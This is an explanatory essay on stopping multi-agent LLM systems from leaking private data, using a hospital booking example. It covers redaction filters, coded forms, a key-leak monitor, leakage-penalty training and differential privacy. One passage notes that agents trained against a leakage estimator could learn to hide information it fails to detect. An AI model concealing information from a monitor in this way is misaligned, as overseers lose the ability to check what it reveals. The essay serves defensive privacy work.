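| Three agents; writer gets all events, marked private or public, and the transcript | 5.0% | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| The same, without the transcript | 8.5% | 10.0% | 17.5% |
| Three agents; writer gets only public events and no transcript | 15.0% | 8.5% | 23.0% |

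Li and colleagues emphasise that revealed secrets fell from 23.0% to 5.0%. But omissions rose from 12.0% to 20.0%, so the share of summaries with either failure hardly changed. A single agent that followed the same steps revealed even fewer secrets but omitted public information in about a third of its summaries. Giving the writer the marked events without the transcript produced the best overall result.

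That arrangement wouldn't suit the hospital, because the writer receives the secret along with its marking, which is already a leak if the writer has no permission to know it. Only the arrangement in the last row is meant to keep the secret from the writer, yet 15.0% of its summaries contained the secret. The writer had no other source, so the extractor and checker must have passed the secret on as public information.

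Withholding the source can also make summaries less complete. With the weaker LLaMA-3.1-70B and two agents, a writer that received only public events, not the transcript, revealed the secret in 0.5% of summaries but omitted public information in 47.0%. Newer models may do better on both measures. Li and colleagues also point out that someone has to write the checker's rules by hand for each field, such as medicine or law.

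### Replacing prose with fixed values

A permitted field can still contain too much if an agent may write anything in it. The hospital can instead let the agent choose from a list and have ordinary code reject everything else. This also limits what a careless or compromised agent can send. If a message *O* has *k* possible values, the most it can reveal about a secret *S* is

I(*S*; *O*) ≤ H(*O*) ≤ log₂ *k*

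A message restricted to one of *k* values can reveal at most log₂ *k* bits, the amount of information it contains when all the values are equally likely. Over *m* such messages, the limit is log₂(*k*ᵐ) = *m* log₂ *k* bits. For example, one choice among four values can reveal at most 2 bits, and three such choices can reveal at most 6.

In the earlier clinic example, with eight equally common conditions and four kinds of appointment, the hospital can use a form. The records agent sends the patient's reference number and one of four codes, and the patient gets any fasting instructions directly.

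| Code | Booking | Patients who need it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Endoscopy room, 120 minutes | Crohn's disease or a recent bowel infection |
| B | Endoscopy room, 60 minutes | Stomach ulcer or coeliac disease |
| C | Ultrasound room, 30 minutes | Gallstones or fatty liver disease |
| D | Consulting room, 20 minutes | Reflux or irritable bowel syndrome |

The form contains no medical terms, but each code still narrows the diagnosis to two equally likely conditions. As before, that removes 2 of the 3 bits of uncertainty, the most that four values allow. The form's advantage over prose is that the agent cannot make a single code reveal more.

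The hospital could reduce this to 1 bit by merging A with B and C with D. Every endoscopy would then get 120 minutes, and everyone else would get 30 minutes in an ultrasound room. If the four groups are equally large, the average booking would rise from 57.5 to 75 minutes, so hiding the extra bit would take about 30% more room time. Some patients, such as those who need an interpreter, also don't fit any code, and adding a fifth code for them would raise the limit again.

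Other fields also add to the amount of information the form can carry. If the records agent also chose one of 14 dates, the form would have 56 possible values and could carry up to 5.8 bits, more than enough to identify any of the eight conditions. Letting the scheduling agent choose the date would be safer.

A form that reveals little on average can still reveal some patients' exact diagnoses. Suppose codes A, B and C each stood for a single condition and D covered the other five. The form would reveal about 1.5 bits on average, less than before, but it would reveal the exact diagnosis of three patients in eight. The hospital should check both the average and what each code reveals.

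PlanTwin hides what a file contains much better than which file it is, because the fields in its descriptions can together identify the file. Size, age and sensitivity have three categories each, so those fields alone allow 27 combinations. Yu and colleagues tested whether someone with a description could pick out the right file from 15 candidates. Random guessing succeeded 6.6% of the time. Knowing the kind of file raised the success rate to 33.5%, adding its role raised it to 78.6%, and using every field raised it to 94.1%.

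To limit this, PlanTwin assigns points to every field and stops describing a file once its total reaches a limit. The file's role counts for 2 points, for example, and each link to another file counts for 3. The matching test ran without these limits, so its results don't show how much they help. Tightening the limits lowered the plan score, from about 0.80 at three-quarters of the standard limits to 0.51 at a quarter. The points are only rough weights that Yu and colleagues chose. A hospital with a short form can count the possible values instead.

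### Redacting according to the reader

Some handoffs need prose. A doctor who takes over a patient's care can't work from four codes. In that case, a filter can check the text on its way to each reader. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* introduces a filter called RECONS, which works in three stages:

1. **Detect.** Pattern searches, a model that recognises names and similar items, and a judge model look for protected values.
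2. **Decide.** A policy determines whether this recipient may have each value.
3. **Transform.** If the recipient may not, RECONS encrypts identifiers in a way that preserves their format, replaces names with pseudonyms, and rewrites sensitive phrases. If these methods fail, it deletes the value.

The study tested RECONS on 405 scenarios that it had not used for tuning. The scenarios contained 34,884 occurrences of protected values, and recipients were authorized to see only 303 of them. The study compared RECONS with Presidio, a common tool for finding personal data, and with blanket redaction, which deletes every value the detector finds.

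| Filter | Unauthorised values still disclosed | Authorised values kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 0.0% |
| Presidio | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Blanket redaction | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |
| RECONS with the same list of permitted fields for every recipient | 29.81% | 100% |

RECONS removed about as much as blanket redaction while keeping far more of what recipients were allowed to see. But the comparison of authorised values uses only ten scenarios, because the other 395 had no field that anyone was allowed to receive. The study also does not explain why unfiltered text scored 0.0%, when unchanged text should keep every authorised value. The last row suggests that a simple list of permitted fields would have done nearly as well here. Checking the recipient should matter more in a hospital, where the pharmacy may be allowed to see a diagnosis that the booking desk is not.

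The RECONS filter failed to detect 95.5% of the 10,116 unauthorised values that got past it, so better detection would help much more than better rewriting. Recipients could still see 55.7% of unauthorised facts that depend on meaning, such as diagnoses, compared with 23.3% of formatted values such as account numbers and 17.6% of names and similar values. RECONS also did worst on tool-call arguments, where 43.9% of unauthorised values remained.

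Rewriting can still leak restricted information. In one case, the model replaced "pending harassment lawsuit" with "a pending legal matter", and the judge counted this as a disclosure. A vaguer phrase would be safer but less useful to the reader. The study did not measure whether agents could still complete their tasks with the filtered text.

A filter can act on passwords and other keys while the model is still writing them. *PRISM* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) describes a monitor that detects when a model's predictions of the next piece of text become unusually certain, as they do when it starts to copy a key. The monitor combines this with other signals and interrupts the output before the key is complete. On 2,000 synthetic tasks with a four-agent pipeline, keys leaked in 71.2% of tasks without a defence, 65.8% with Presidio and none with the monitor.

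It is unclear how often the monitor changes outputs. Tapwal and colleagues report that 89.3% of outputs passed through unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with the monitor having to alter the output in most tasks. The method also may not work for diagnoses, because a term like "Crohn's disease" is ordinary vocabulary rather than a random string.

### Why a detector cannot stop reconstruction

Even a detector that found every stated diagnosis would let the records agent's original request through, because fasting and bowel preparation aren't protected values. They identify the patient only when combined with the patient's age and the old bookings, which aren't in the message.

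To catch this, a filter would have to estimate how much the message improves the recipient's guess, given everything else the recipient knows, and then remove details that the booking needs. Fixed values work better because the designer can work out in advance what each code reveals. RECONS's evaluation did not include such inference, so the 29.25% figure includes only facts that the text still disclosed.

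The text around a redaction can hint at what was removed. A deleted phrase after "the patient's long-standing" suggests a chronic disease. RECONS always replaces a name with the same pseudonym. This keeps messages coherent but also lets a reader link every message about one patient, so a reader who identifies the patient once can identify them in all of those messages.

### Training agents to reveal less

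A hospital that controls its own models can also train them to write less revealing messages. Asif and Amiri add a penalty to the usual training objective:

total loss = task loss + Σ βᵢ Î(*O*ᵢ; *S*ᵢ)

Here Î(*O*ᵢ; *S*ᵢ) is the estimate of agent *i*'s leakage also used in the depth measurements, and βᵢ sets how much weight that estimate gets relative to the task. Training alternates between improving the network that makes the estimate and teaching the agents to do their task while lowering the estimate.

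When two 4-billion-parameter Qwen agents answered medical questions, the penalty reduced estimated leakage from 0.54 to 0.06. The rate at which an adversary failed to infer the secret rose from 38% to 82%, while success on harmless tasks fell from 94% to 88%. With five agents, the adversary's failure rate rose from 22% to 71%, and task success fell from 88% to 81%.

A test on the PrivacyLens benchmark is closer to the hospital's problem, because the secrets in those medical tests were not facts about patients. With two agents of 2 billion parameters, the share of helpful actions that leaked fell from 61% to 25%, and the share of actions that were helpful fell from 90% to 86%. This is a large improvement for a modest loss of helpfulness, but a quarter of the helpful actions still leaked.

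All the models in these tests were small, and larger ones might encode the same information more subtly. The estimate could also be too low, because the agents train against the network that produces it and could learn to hide information in ways it doesn't detect. Asif and Amiri partly address this by training a separate adversary, whose accuracy also fell as the penalty increased, but a hospital should test with a stronger adversary.

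Training has to come after the other options because it reduces leaks on average but can't guarantee that a particular message won't leak anything. It also requires access to the model's parameters, which providers of commercial models rarely give. Finally, training can't remove information that the task itself reveals. For example, if patients with Crohn's disease need longer appointments than patients with reflux, correct bookings for the two groups will differ however the model is trained.

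### Where differential privacy fits

Differential privacy is a guarantee that one person's data will make little difference to a published result. For two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's record, a randomised computation *M* must satisfy

P(*M*(*D*) = *o*) ≤ e^ε P(*M*(*D*′) = *o*), for every possible output *o*

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. The usual method is to add random noise, which works well for totals over many people. Suppose an agent reports how many patients had a colonoscopy this month. A standard form of noise with ε = 0.5 would change the count by two on average, which hardly matters if the true figure is 400. It would also make it hard to tell 19 from 20, the difference that revealed the 26-year-old's diagnosis in the earlier ward example. The agent must still limit queries, because the ε values of the answers add up and someone who could repeat a question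 freely could average out the noise.

A handoff about one patient is different, because that patient's data is supposed to determine the result. Suppose the records agent randomised its choice among the four booking codes so that no code was more than e^ε times as likely for one diagnosis as for another. The most accurate way to do this gives the right code with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 3). With ε = 1, only 48% of patients would get the right appointment. To get 95% right, e^ε would have to be 57, so a code could be 57 times as likely for one diagnosis as for another, which would give very little protection.

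Yu and colleagues consider differential privacy difficult to apply to prompts written in ordinary language, and better suited to training models or to statistics about groups. RECONS includes a related method that adds noise to numbers, but none of the protected values in its test data needed it. The hospital should use differential privacy for its monthly statistics and a short form for its bookings.

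### A release test for one handoff

The hospital can test a handoff as a whole before using it. It should set its limits before the test, so that nobody adjusts them to fit the results. The example below assumes 400 test patients with internally consistent files, a scheduling agent with no useful side information, and the four-code form. The results are invented, except for the reconstruction gain, which follows from the form.

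| What to check | How to check it | Example result |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | Remove each field and see whether bookings fail | Reference number and booking code |
| Permitted recipients | List everyone who can read the channel, including logs, and compare them with the policy | Scheduling agent, calendar users and the booking system's operator, all permitted |
| Measured disclosure | Count messages that state a protected fact | 0 of 400, so the true rate is probably below 0.75% |
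| Reconstruction gain | Compare guesses of the diagnosis with and without the message | From 12.5% to 50%, a gain of 37.5 points |
| Task success | Compare correct bookings with those made from free text | 388 of 400, against 392 with free text |

The four-code form would pass a test that checked only for stated diagnoses, but it would fail if the hospital limited the reconstruction gain to 15 points. The two-code version would pass with a gain of 12.5 points, but the hospital could use it only if it could spare the extra room time. If it couldn't, someone with the authority to release the information would have to decide whether the four-code form was acceptable.

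In the real test, the guesser should have the recipient's side information and any earlier messages, because a form that reveals little the first time may reveal more when the same patient returns. The hospital should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the agent framework, the form or the list of readers.
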